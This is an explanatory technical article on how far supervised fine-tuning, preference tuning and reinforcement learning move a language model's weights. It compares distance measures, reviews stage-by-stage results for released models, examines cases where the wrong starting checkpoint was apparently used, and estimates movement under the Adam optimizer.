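# How far fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning move a language model's weights

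## What is compared, and how is the distance calculated?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, usually the longest stage, teaches the model to predict enormous amounts of text from the web, books and code, and produces the base model. Shorter stages, together called post-training, teach the base model to follow instructions, answer in a certain style or work through mathematics problems. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Subtracting the checkpoint before a stage from the checkpoint after it gives the weight update, the net change that stage made to the weights.

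Engineers want to know the size of this update because it affects whether many variants of one base model can share memory. Other researchers take a small update as a sign that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already had, or that a training method will make the model forget less. Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's is simple, but researchers have no agreed way to summarize billions of differences in one number, and the same two checkpoints can look close or far apart depending on the formula.

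### The weights and the training stages

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically structured layers, often a few dozen. The model converts text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds something to each vector. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention combines information from different tokens. The query and key matrices determine how much information a token receives from each earlier one, the value matrix determines what that information is, and the output matrix converts the result into an update to the token's vector. The MLP works on each vector separately. Its gate and up matrices expand the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, called neurons, and its down matrix brings the result back to the original size.

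That makes seven matrices per layer. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measures these seven in all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, for a total of 168 matrices. The count excludes the embedding table and output head, which translate between tokens and vectors. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use only the four attention matrices, while Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, adds each layer's normalization weights, which are short lists of scale factors that multiply the vector's channels before it reaches the matrices.

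Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to each token of example answers. Preference training tends to follow. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes fixed pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that DPO needs no separate reward model and no newly generated answers during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. The language model then generates its own answers, and an algorithm, often PPO, makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often the last stage, also trains on the model's own answers, but a program checks them, for instance against a known solution. Its most common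 algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining, then SFT, then reinforcement learning as the conventional order, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from its base model to reinforcement learning. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) lists 12 training chains. OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, while some branches of Qwen2.5-Math-7B start PPO directly from the base model.

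A distance means little unless the reader knows which checkpoint the training stage started from. The updates from successive stages add up to the total update, but their lengths generally do not add up to its length. Updates of length 3 and 4 leave the model 7 away from where it began if they point in the same direction, 5 away if they are at right angles, and 1 away if they point in opposite directions.

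### Five measures

W is a weight matrix before a training stage, W′ is the same matrix after it, and ΔW = W′ − W is the update. The sums below run over all entries of the matrix.

The Frobenius norm of the update is

‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔW²).

The L2 norm of the weight change is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of weights, with each weight as one coordinate. It is above zero if any weight has changed, but it grows with the number of weights. If each of n weights moves by δ, the norm is δ√n, so a model with 8 billion weights has a norm √8 ≈ 2.8 times as large as one with 1 billion, even though every weight moved equally far. It also doesn't account for how large the weights were at the start. Zhao, Gong and colleagues use the raw norm to compare layers. That is reasonable within one model, where the layers have the same shape, although a layer can still score high merely because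 its starting weights were larger. The raw norm would not be suitable for comparing their 1-billion-parameter model with their 32-billion-parameter one.

Relative change repairs this by dividing by the norm of the starting weights:

r = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖.

The factor √n cancels in the ratio, and a value of 0.01 means that the norm of the update is 1% of the norm of the matrix it changes. Relative change doesn't measure the update's direction or distinguish a large change to a few weights from a small change to all of them.

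Cosine similarity measures the angle between old and new weights:

cos = Σ W·W′ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖).

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two weight matrices point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. Multiplying every weight by the same positive factor leaves it at exactly 1, which is one reason Wang reports it alongside relative change. It also changes very little for small updates. When the norm of the weights barely changes, cos ≈ 1 − r²/2, where r is the relative change, so a relative change of 0.01 gives 0.99995 and one of 0.14 still gives 0.99. A reported cosine above 0.99 is therefore consistent with distances that differ by more than a factor of ten.

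The relative gap ratio uses absolute values instead of squares:

σ = Σ|W − W′| / (Σ|W| + Σ|W′|).

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of RLVR, uses the gap ratio, which divides the sum of the absolute changes by the sum of the absolute weights of both models. It runs from 0 to 1. Because the denominator counts the weights twice, a small update's gap ratio is roughly half its summed absolute change as a share of the original weights. The paper reports a gap ratio of 0.00143 for a Qwen2.5-32B model after reinforcement learning, so the absolute changes sum to about 0.29% of the absolute weights. Doubling the gap ratio still doesn't make it interchangeable with a relative change based on the Frobenius norm, because that norm squares the changes before summing them. One weight that moves by 1 and ten thousand weights that each move by 0.01 give the same Frobenius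 norm, but the absolute changes sum to 1 for the single weight and 100 for the ten thousand.

Update sparsity is the share of weights that did not change:

sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / n.

An update's sparsity is the share of weights it leaves unchanged, so it depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two stored values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. *TopoTuner* (2026), a paper on selective fine-tuning, sets the limit at 0.000001, and Altaf treats values as equal only if they are identical. An update that moved every weight by 0.000005 would be 100% sparse by the first test and 0% sparse by the other two. Rounding in the 16-bit format that most checkpoints use can also erase small changes. Sparsity also doesn't measure how far the remaining weights moved.

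### A worked example

If a matrix W has rows (2, −1) and (4, 2), and training changes the bottom row to (4.3, 2.4), the update has rows (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4).

The Frobenius norm of W′ − W is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The norm of W is √(4 + 1 + 16 + 4) = 5, so the relative change is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The products of old and new entries sum to 4 + 1 + 17.2 + 4.8 = 27, and the norm of W′ is √29.25 ≈ 5.408, so the cosine similarity is 27 / (5 × 5.408) ≈ 0.998. The absolute changes sum to 0.7, and the absolute weights sum to 9 before and 9.7 after, so the relative gap ratio is 0.7 / (9 + 9.7) ≈ 0.037. Two of the four entries are unchanged, so the sparsity is 50%.

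The table sets this beside two other changes to the same matrix.

| Change to W | Norm of update | Relative change | Cosine | Relative gap ratio | Update sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row becomes (4.3, 2.4) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.037 | 50% |
| Every entry multiplied by 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 0.048 | 0% |
| The two rows trade places | 5.10 | 1.02 | 0.480 | 0.556 | 0% |

The targeted edit and the uniform scaling have the same relative change but very different sparsity. Swapping the rows produces by far the largest distance on every measure of size, but inside a network it can leave the output unchanged.

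### From one matrix to a whole model

A model has hundreds of matrices, and there are two common ways to combine their changes into a single relative change. Qi and colleagues take the norm of the update over all seven matrix types and all layers together, and divide it by the norm of all the starting weights. Wang computes a ratio for each set of weights, averages the ratios within each layer, and then averages over layers.

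Averaging the ratios for each matrix gives a different result from pooling all the weights into one ratio. Suppose a model has two matrices, with norms 10 and 1, and training moves each by 0.1. The separate ratios are 0.01 and 0.1, which average 0.055. Pooling gives √(0.1² + 0.1²) / √(10² + 1²) ≈ 0.014, about a quarter of that. The pooled figure mostly reflects the matrices with the largest norms. In the average, a normalization vector with a few thousand entries counts as much as an MLP matrix with tens of millions.

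Averages can hide outliers, so Wang also checked the most-changed component in each layer for three model pairs. Its ratio was about 1.5 to 2 times the layer's average, so no single matrix had moved far more than the others in its layer. These figures need some care, though, because the average for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its instruction-tuned version is 0.006 in the main results but 0.016 in this check, which is supposed to start from the same number. Averaging can also affect cosines. Wang notes that the average of the components' cosines matches a single cosine computed over their joined weights only when all parts of the layer moved by similar amounts.

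*TopoTuner* computes the ratio |Δw| / |w| for each weight, then averages the ratios. After ordinary full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on grade-school mathematics, the average is 12.57%, even though only 14.63% of the weights moved by more than 0.000001. The likely reason is that weights near zero dominate the average, since a tiny change can double them.

### Different weights, same function

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys transformations like this. In a transformer's MLP, the swap reorders rows of the gate and up matrices and the matching columns of the down matrix. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) includes reordering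 them among a transformer block's symmetries. Normalization adds a continuous symmetry, since multiplying one channel's normalization weight by some factor and dividing the matching columns of the query, key and value matrices by the same factor leaves the result unchanged.

These changes affect all the measures above. Wang tested how badly the measures can mislead as a result, using layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose MLP has 8,960 neurons. Randomly reordering the base model's neurons changed no output by more than 0.0000095, which is rounding error. But it reduced the cosine between the base model's MLP weights and those of the instruction-tuned version from about 1.000 to 0.002. With the norms unchanged, that corresponds to a relative change of about 1.41, the distance expected between two unrelated matrices of equal norm.

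Reordering the attention heads in one layer of each of three models also lowered the cosine of the attention weights, from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. Rescaling the normalization channels by random factors between 0.5 and 2 left the cosine between 0.94 and 0.97 but raised a symmetric version of the relative change by a factor of 7 to 23. A large weight distance is therefore not by itself evidence that two models behave differently.

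KL divergence is the usual measure of how far training has moved a model's behaviour. It compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. It is zero for the reordered model, however large the weight distance is. The result depends on which text is used, whereas weight distance can be calculated from the two checkpoints alone.

Weight distance is still usable for models that share a starting checkpoint, because training changes the weights in small steps and each neuron keeps its place in the network. For two neurons to swap places, each one's weights would have to move all the way to the other's values. If most neurons did this, the relative change would approach 1.4 and the cosine would fall sharply, as in Wang's control. The cosines above 0.99 between base and instruction-tuned models rule out swapping on that scale. The weights could still drift slightly along the rescaling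 directions, so part of a measured distance may have no effect on the model's outputs.

It is worth checking that the two models being compared share a starting point. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on compressing stored models, found only minor weight-by-weight differences between Llama 3.1 8B and three of its fine-tuned variants, but much larger ones between that base and models from the Mistral 7B family. Published labels do not always show whether two models share a start. When Altaf compared the released SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B with the main release of its supposed base model, the cosine was 0.00 over all 112 matrices. The two did not share even their initial random weights. A checkpoint from a separate branch of the base model's training gave 0.995, so Altaf used that one as the start of the SFT stage. A few strong directions dominated the difference between the mismatched pair almost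 as much as in the real SFT update, so this property would not have revealed the mismatch. A low cosine does not always mean that the base is wrong, since Altaf found cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with the correct base for specialist models that developers had trained much further on code or mathematics.

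## How far are released models from the checkpoints they started from?

Supervised fine-tuning has moved the weights of released models by 0.6% to 29% of their norm. The preference training or reinforcement learning that follows has usually moved them by less than 1%. These figures come from models whose developers have published the weights from before and after training, and the largest model in the main studies has 14 billion parameters. Closed models may follow the same pattern, but people outside the company can't check because they see only the model's answers.

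### The distance at each stage

Qi and colleagues provide the most complete set of measurements. They report relative weight changes, pooled over all layers, for 29 pairs of checkpoints from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table groups their results by type of training.

| Training between the two checkpoints | Models | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions or mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (two versions), Llama-3-8B, DeepSeekMath-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1, OLMo 2 7B | 0.006 to 0.073 |
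| SFT on long reasoning | MiMo-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-8B | 0.189 to 0.290 |
| DPO after SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OLMo 2 7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.0003, 0.002, 0.007 |
| PPO-based RLHF after SFT | Llama-3-8B | 0.001 |
| DPO and reinforcement learning together, after SFT | OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B | 0.002, 0.002 |
| RLVR and related methods after SFT | six runs on five models | 0.001 to 0.005 |
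| RLVR and related methods directly from the base model | four runs on two base models | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Starting checkpoint in doubt | UniReason-14B (SFT and GRPO), SkyRL-Agent-8B (GRPO) | 0.081 to 0.084 |

The "related methods" include PRIME, which also rewards parts of an answer, and RAFT, which fine-tunes the model on its own high-scoring answers. The three results in the last row are probably not what they appear to be. The end of this section explains why, and the comparisons before it exclude them.

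The median SFT stage has a relative change of about 0.056. The median for the training that follows SFT is 0.002, roughly 28 times smaller. A gap also appears when SFT and reinforcement learning start from the same model, so the order of the stages does not fully explain it. Xiaomi trained the MiMo-7B base model separately with each method, and SFT moved the weights by 0.189 while reinforcement learning moved them by 0.002. One set of Qwen2.5-Math-7B models shows a smaller gap, with 0.006 for SFT, 0.001 for PPO and 0.005 for RAFT. These runs also differed in their data, learning rates and number of steps, so they do not isolate the effect of the training method.

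How far SFT moves a model depends heavily on the kind of SFT. All four reasoning models moved more than twice as far as any of the six models trained on general instructions or ordinary mathematics solutions. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1 and has a relative change of 0.192. The smallest SFT update, 0.006, is slightly smaller than the largest DPO update, 0.007. The training stage is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to the size of an update, and the three DPO updates alone differ by a factor of more than 20.

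The OLMo models are useful here because the Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints from between the training stages. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT moved the weights by a relative distance of 0.073 and DPO by another 0.002. The distance from the SFT checkpoint to the final model, which covers both DPO and RLVR, is also 0.002, so RLVR can't have added much. If RLVR moved the weights at right angles to the DPO update, its relative change was at most about 0.002, even allowing for rounding in the published figures.

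Altaf measured each stage of the smaller OLMo 2 1B separately and found changes of 9.8% for SFT, 0.4% for DPO and 0.3% for reinforcement learning. The contrast is greater in OLMo 3 7B, where the SFT stage, which taught long reasoning, moved the weights roughly 100 times as far as DPO and reinforcement learning together (a relative change of 0.248 versus 0.002).

The smallest numbers are good evidence that a training stage changed the weights little, but they are too coarse for close comparisons. Qi and colleagues appear to round nearly all of them to three decimal places, so a reported 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015. Storage adds more rounding error because most checkpoints use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about 8 significant bits. Altaf split each OLMo 2 1B update into independent directions of change and simulated this rounding. Only 13% of the directions in the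 DPO update, and 3% in the reinforcement learning update, were stronger than anything rounding alone could produce. The figures of 0.4% for DPO and 0.3% for reinforcement learning therefore don't show that DPO moves weights farther.

All these figures leave out the embedding table, so they could miss a large change there. Altaf gives a number for only one model, Qwen3-0.6B. Post-training changed its embeddings by 13%, about as much as the matrices inside its layers.

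### How the distances add up

For successive updates *a* and *b* at an angle θ, the total distance follows from

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ.

If the updates from the two stages are at right angles, the last term is zero and the total distance is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. This is very nearly the case when preference training or reinforcement learning follows SFT.

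Qi and colleagues measured the angle in 12 such sequences. They used singular value decomposition to split each base matrix into channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a singular value. An update can change the singular values, mix the channels, or add something that lies outside them. The researchers compared the mixing parts of the SFT update and the later update. In every sequence, the median cosine over all matrices was below 0.008, and a cosine of 0.008 corresponds to an angle of about 89.5 degrees.

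Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a good example because its later stage was the largest of the 12. SFT moved it by 0.038 and DPO by a further 0.007. At right angles these combine to

√(0.038² + 0.007²) ≈ 0.039.

The total would have been 0.045 if DPO had moved the weights in the same direction as SFT, and 0.031 if it had moved them in the opposite direction. The SFT and DPO figures have different denominators, because the DPO figure is divided by the norm of the weights after SFT. That norm differs from the original by at most 3.8%, too little to affect the result.

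The OLMo 2 1B measurements provide a separate check, using the whole update instead of only the mixing part. The three stages' updates of 9.8%, 0.4% and 0.3% would total 9.81% if they were at right angles and 10.5% if they all pointed the same way. Altaf reports that the complete update from base to final model is the same size as the SFT update to within 0.1 percentage points, which fits 9.81% but not 10.5%.

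Most of the near-orthogonality is expected in a space with so many dimensions, so it is not good evidence that reinforcement learning avoids what SFT changed. Two random updates to a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, because there are nearly 17 million directions in which they can differ. Qi and colleagues therefore compared their results with random updates to matrices of the same shapes. In three sequences the angle was indistinguishable from chance. In three others the later update pointed very slightly along the SFT update, and in the remaining six it pointed very slightly against it. They interpret the negative cosines as a partial reversal of SFT. The effect may be real, but it is far too weak to matter for distance. A cosine of −0.008 would reduce Mistral's total by less than 0.0001.

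Because the squares of the update sizes add, a stage with a small update barely changes the total. For OLMo 3 7B, an update of 0.248 from SFT and one of 0.002 from DPO and reinforcement learning give a total of 0.248008. If DPO and reinforcement learning had moved the model twice as far, the total would have been 0.248032. The distance between a base model and its final version therefore mostly measures SFT, and a reader can't infer from it how much preference training or reinforcement learning the model received.

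### From base model to instruct model

Many developers publish only the base model and the final instruction-tuned model, usually called the instruct model, so outsiders can measure only the total change in weights between the two. The table combines figures from Wang, whose averages include short vectors such as the normalization weights, with figures from Altaf, which cover only the seven matrices.

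| Model | Average with short vectors | Seven matrices only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.078 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | | 0.062 |
| SmolLM2-360M | | 0.076 |
| SmolLM2-135M | | 0.081 |
| Qwen3-8B | | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | |
| Qwen3-0.6B | | 0.127 |
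| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | |

Qwen2.5-0.5B is listed at 0.045 in Wang's column and 0.078 in the other, probably because the two averages were taken differently. Each Qwen2.5 layer stores twelve sets of weights: seven matrices, three bias vectors and two normalization vectors. If Wang averaged over all twelve and the five vectors hardly moved, a change of 0.078 in the matrices would average out to 7/12 × 0.078 ≈ 0.046. For models like this one, Wang's figures understate how far the matrices moved.

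Wang's main results and outlier check also differ for models other than Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has 0.016 in the check. Qwen2.5-3B has 0.011 in the main results and 0.007 in the check, and Llama-3.2-1B has 0.156 and 0.122. Mistral changes less than Qwen2.5-3B in the main results but more in the check, so the order among the least-changed models is unreliable. Both change much less than Llama-3.2-1B in either set of results.

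What explains that gap? Wang contrasts Mistral-7B-v0.3, described as mostly trained with SFT, with the "heavier-RLHF" Llama-3.2 models, and calls their larger distances consistent with more aggressive RLHF. The stage-by-stage measurements make this unlikely. Suppose that SFT moved Llama-3.2-3B by 0.045, which is the total for Llama-3.1-8B. To reach 0.110, the rest of the training would have needed a relative change of

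√(0.110² − 0.045²) ≈ 0.100

at right angles to SFT. That is about 14 times the largest preference or reinforcement learning update after SFT that Qi and colleagues found, and 100 times the one PPO-based RLHF update in their table, which was on Llama-3-8B. By contrast, a single SFT stage could easily cover the whole distance. Four of the SFT stages in their table went farther than either Llama-3.2 model.

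This does not prove that SFT was responsible. Meta may have used unusually long or forceful preference training for Llama, and only checkpoints saved between training stages would show which stage moved the weights. Wang also warns that architecture, data and training recipe differ between the families. Even so, RLHF is a poor default explanation for a large distance.

Model size is another possible explanation. The Llama-3.2 models are small, and in several families the smaller models moved farther. The figure falls from 0.127 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.081 for the smallest SmolLM2 model to 0.062 for the largest. For OLMo 2, the SFT update was 0.098 at 1 billion parameters and 0.073 at 7 billion. However, Qwen2.5-7B moved slightly farther than Qwen2.5-3B. Size itself may not be the cause, because developers may choose higher learning rates for small models.

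Older releases show how much a developer's choices can change the distance within one model family. Wang found a distance of 0.140 for Mistral-7B-v0.1, from September 2023, and 0.006 for v0.3, from May 2024. The distance was 0.610 for Google's first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.049 for its successor. Llama's distance hardly changed over about the same period, from 0.052 for Llama-2-7B to 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the three families moved much less in the later version, but that is too few to establish a trend, and the distance rose again for the Llama-3.2 models.

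Two developers also trained chat models from Mistral-7B-v0.1 and moved its weights by different amounts. Mistral's own instruct version is 0.140 away from the base, while Zephyr, which other developers trained with SFT and DPO, is about 0.039 away. The two figures come from different averaging methods, but including short vectors that barely move would make Mistral's figure smaller. The difference therefore comes mainly from how the two developers trained.

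Weights move much further when a developer continues pretraining on a new body of text. Alibaba made the Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math models by training the general base models extensively on code or mathematics. Wang gives relative changes of 0.305 to 0.831 for four of these models. Altaf gives 0.89 and 0.92 for two Coder models and 1.56 for a Math model. A value above 1 means the update has a larger norm than the weights it changed.

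The two studies disagree sharply where they overlap. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Wang reports a relative change of 0.358 and Altaf reports 0.92. Wang's own cosine for this pair, 0.704, suggests that 0.358 is too low. If the cosine between two versions of a matrix is *c*, the relative change must be at least √(1 − c²), because no vector at that angle can be closer to the original. For a cosine of 0.704, the minimum is 0.71. Averaging over several sets of weights can lower this minimum somewhat, but even if the five short vectors had not moved at all and the seven matrices had cosines similar to one another, the average would be at least 0.5. Wang's figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B have the same problem. The 0.831 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is compatible with its cosine and close to Altaf's results for the smaller Coder models. Overall, the changes in these specialists appear to be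 about as large as their original weights, and several times larger than the changes in nearly all the instruct models.

### When the starting checkpoint is wrong

Subtracting the wrong checkpoint can give a result that looks reasonable. The mismatch that Altaf found for OLMo 2 1B is easy to detect from the cosine alone, which is 0.00. With that cosine and similar norms, the relative change would be about 1.41 instead of 0.098.

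Measuring from the wrong starting checkpoint is harder to notice when the candidates are closely related. The last phase of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining had three parallel runs, and its developers used only the third. The cosine between that run's final checkpoint and the SFT model is 0.995, which is consistent with the measured relative change of 0.098. The other two runs have cosines of 0.991 with the SFT model. Measuring from one of them would give a relative change of about 0.13, more than a third too high. The cosine would still be above 0.99, as it is for every genuine base and instruct pair that Altaf checked.

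The last row of the stage table probably contains errors of this kind. It includes two reinforcement learning results, 0.081 and 0.0825, while the largest of the others is 0.007. The first is for SkyRL-Agent-WebResearch-8B, which was trained to do research on the web. The second is for UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which was trained on mathematics with GRPO and has a sister model trained with SFT. All three models derive from Qwen3, whose names are easy to confuse. In Alibaba's previous generation, "Qwen2.5-7B" was the base model and the tuned version had "Instruct" in its name, whereas "Qwen3-14B" is the tuned model and its base is "Qwen3-14B-Base".

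Qi and colleagues measured how far both UniReason models had moved from Qwen3-14B. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured them from Qwen3-14B-Base and found that 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. A weight counts as unchanged, in effect, if both checkpoints store exactly the same bf16 value. That many exact matches would be very surprising if the model had started from the tuned Qwen3-14B, since Altaf found that Alibaba's own post-training left only 2.1% of the weights identical to the base in the corresponding 8-billion-parameter pair.

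The developers' model cards, the descriptions published with the weights, do not make clear which checkpoint the models started from. The card from ReasoningTransferability, the account that released the models, lists "qwen3-14b" as the base of the reinforcement learning model, which may be why Qi and colleagues used that checkpoint. But ReasoningTransferability's *UniReason Qwen3 14B think SFT* (2025), the card for the sister model, names the Qwen3-14B-Base architecture as its foundation.

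The distances suggest that the UniReason models were compared with the wrong checkpoint. If they started from Qwen3-14B-Base, subtracting Qwen3-14B's weights from theirs mostly measures Alibaba's post-training, in reverse. That post-training moved the 8-billion-parameter model by 0.084, close to the 0.0825 and 0.084 that Qi and colleagues report for the two UniReason models.

A wrong reference would also explain why Qi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.982 between the UniReason SFT and reinforcement learning updates, when other pairs of models trained separately from a shared base had cosines between 0.003 and 0.146. Two updates measured from the same wrong checkpoint share the same large error, so they point in nearly the same direction whatever the training did. Qi and colleagues concluded instead that, with the same data and computation, the choice of training method has almost no effect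 on the direction of the update.

The expected cosine is easy to calculate. Suppose the true reinforcement learning update is negligible, so that the shared error accounts for the whole 0.0825. The SFT model's 0.084 then consists of the same error plus a true SFT update at right angles to it, of size

√(0.084² − 0.0825²) ≈ 0.016.

The cosine between the two measured updates would be 0.0825 / 0.084 ≈ 0.982, the same as the reported value. An SFT update of 0.016 would also be ordinary. The exact agreement is partly luck, because 0.084 is a rounded figure and the cosine could be anywhere from about 0.976 to 0.988. Still, the result can be explained without any special similarity between SFT and reinforcement learning.

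SkyRL-Agent appears to have the opposite problem, because Qi and colleagues measured it from Qwen3-8B-Base, but Zhu and colleagues list the tuned Qwen3-8B as its starting point. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the reported 0.081 again consists mostly of Alibaba's post-training, which Altaf put at 0.084 for the same two Qwen models. The singular values also fit this explanation. For each matrix, Qi and colleagues divided the largest change in any singular value by the matrix's largest singular value. The average was 1.29% for SkyRL-Agent and for both UniReason models, but no more than 0.03% for every other reinforcement learning or DPO update.

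We can only infer that these distances were measured from the wrong checkpoints. The inference is strong for UniReason, but for SkyRL-Agent it depends more heavily on Zhu and colleagues having listed the right starting model. Anyone with the published weights could test it by measuring UniReason from Qwen3-14B-Base and SkyRL-Agent from Qwen3-8B. If it is correct, both reinforcement learning distances should fall from about 0.08 to a few thousandths.

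## How do learning rate and number of steps set the distance?

Training changes the weights in many small steps, and a number called the learning rate controls the size of each step. Large steps make reinforcement learning unstable, so developers usually choose lower learning rates for it than for SFT, as Miahi and Belilovsky explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). These lower rates could explain part of the difference in how far the two methods move the weights of released models. Because nearly all language models are trained with some version of the Adam algorithm, the learning rate and the number of steps are enough to estimate how far the weights move.

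### How far Adam moves one weight

At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient *g* for every weight. The gradient's sign shows which way to move the weight to reduce the training error, and its size shows how strongly the error responds. Plain gradient descent, often called SGD, changes the weight by −η*g*, where η is the learning rate. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

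m_t = β₁ m_(t−1) + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_(t−1) + (1 − β₂) g_t²

It then updates the weight:

w_t = w_(t−1) − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε).

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Developers commonly set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95 or 0.999, so *m* mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and *v* reflects a longer history.

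Dividing by √v̂ removes the scale of the gradients. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would both be 100 times larger and the step would stay the same. A weight whose gradient never changes moves by almost exactly η per step.

A step can be larger than η when large gradients follow a period of small ones, because *m* reacts faster than *v*. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step can't exceed 10η when β₂ is 0.999, or 1.41η when it is 0.95. To provoke large steps, they built a sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, and the largest step was 6.57η. They expect steps of about η or less in ordinary training, although they didn't measure this directly.

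The total distance depends on whether the steps add up or cancel. If a weight's gradient always has the same sign and about the same size, the weight moves by about η each time, and after T steps it has moved

d ≈ ηT.

Now suppose the gradients are pure noise, with an average of zero, a typical size of σ and no relation between one batch and the next. Then √v̂ is about σ. Each gradient enters *m* with a weight of 1 − β₁ and fades by a factor of β₁ per step, so its contributions to all later steps add up to (1 − β₁)(1 + β₁ + β₁² + …) = 1. The total movement is therefore about η/σ times the sum of the T gradients. A sum of T independent random numbers of size σ typically has size σ√T, which gives

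d ≈ η√T.

Real gradients are somewhere in between. Let *a* be the average gradient divided by its root-mean-square size, so that *a* is 1 for a constant gradient and 0 for pure noise. The typical distance is then

d ≈ η √(a²T² + (1 − a²)T).

The consistent part grows in proportion to the number of steps, T, and the noise in proportion to √T, so even a weak consistent pull eventually moves the weights further than the noise does. In a run of 1,000 steps, the two parts are equal when *a* is only about 0.03.

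### Estimates for typical training runs

The relative change is roughly a weight's typical movement divided by its typical size. Miahi and Belilovsky found average weight magnitudes of 0.012 to 0.022 in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. If the weights follow a bell curve, their root-mean-square size is about 25% higher, so 0.02 is a reasonable round figure for the typical size.

The table shows the results of both formulas for one plausible reinforcement learning setting and one plausible SFT setting. The measured ranges come from the released models discussed above, each trained with its own settings.

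| | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Steps T | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Estimate if gradients always agree, ηT / 0.02 | 5% | 150% |
| Estimate if gradients are noise, η√T / 0.02 | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| Measured in released models | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.6% to 7.3% for general SFT, 19% to 29% for long reasoning |

The noise estimates fall within the measured ranges for reinforcement learning and general SFT, while the estimates for perfect agreement are far too high. So at settings like these, most of Adam's movement must cancel out. The gradients need not be pure noise, though. With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a relative change of 0.2% corresponds to an *a* of about 0.02, and 0.5% to about 0.1.

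The estimates also reproduce much of the gap in distance between SFT and reinforcement learning. If gradients are treated as noise, the estimated distance is 17 times as large for SFT, with a factor of 10 from the learning rate and 1.7 from the number of steps. The medians for released models differ by a factor of about 28. We should therefore expect a large gap even if the gradients in both kinds of training were equally noisy.

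Pure noise at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ doesn't explain how far SFT on long reasoning moves the weights, because a relative change of 20% would take 160,000 steps. It would take only 3,000 steps if *a* were about 0.13, and fewer at a higher learning rate. The distance alone can't show whether a larger *a* or a higher learning rate is responsible.

Three common settings modify the estimates:

- **Learning-rate decay.** Many developers lower the learning rate during training. A linear decline to zero halves the ηT estimate. It reduces the noise estimate by about 42%, because the squares of the steps add up to a third of what they would be at a constant rate.
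- **Weight decay.** This setting shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where λ is usually 0.1 or less. The shrinkage always points the same way, so it adds up to a relative change of about ηλT. With λ = 0.1, that is 0.3% in the SFT example and 0.01% in the reinforcement learning example.
- **Gradient clipping.** Clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit. If it shrinks every gradient by the same factor, Adam's division undoes it. Clipping an occasional spike does have an effect, because it keeps one unusual batch from dominating the running averages.

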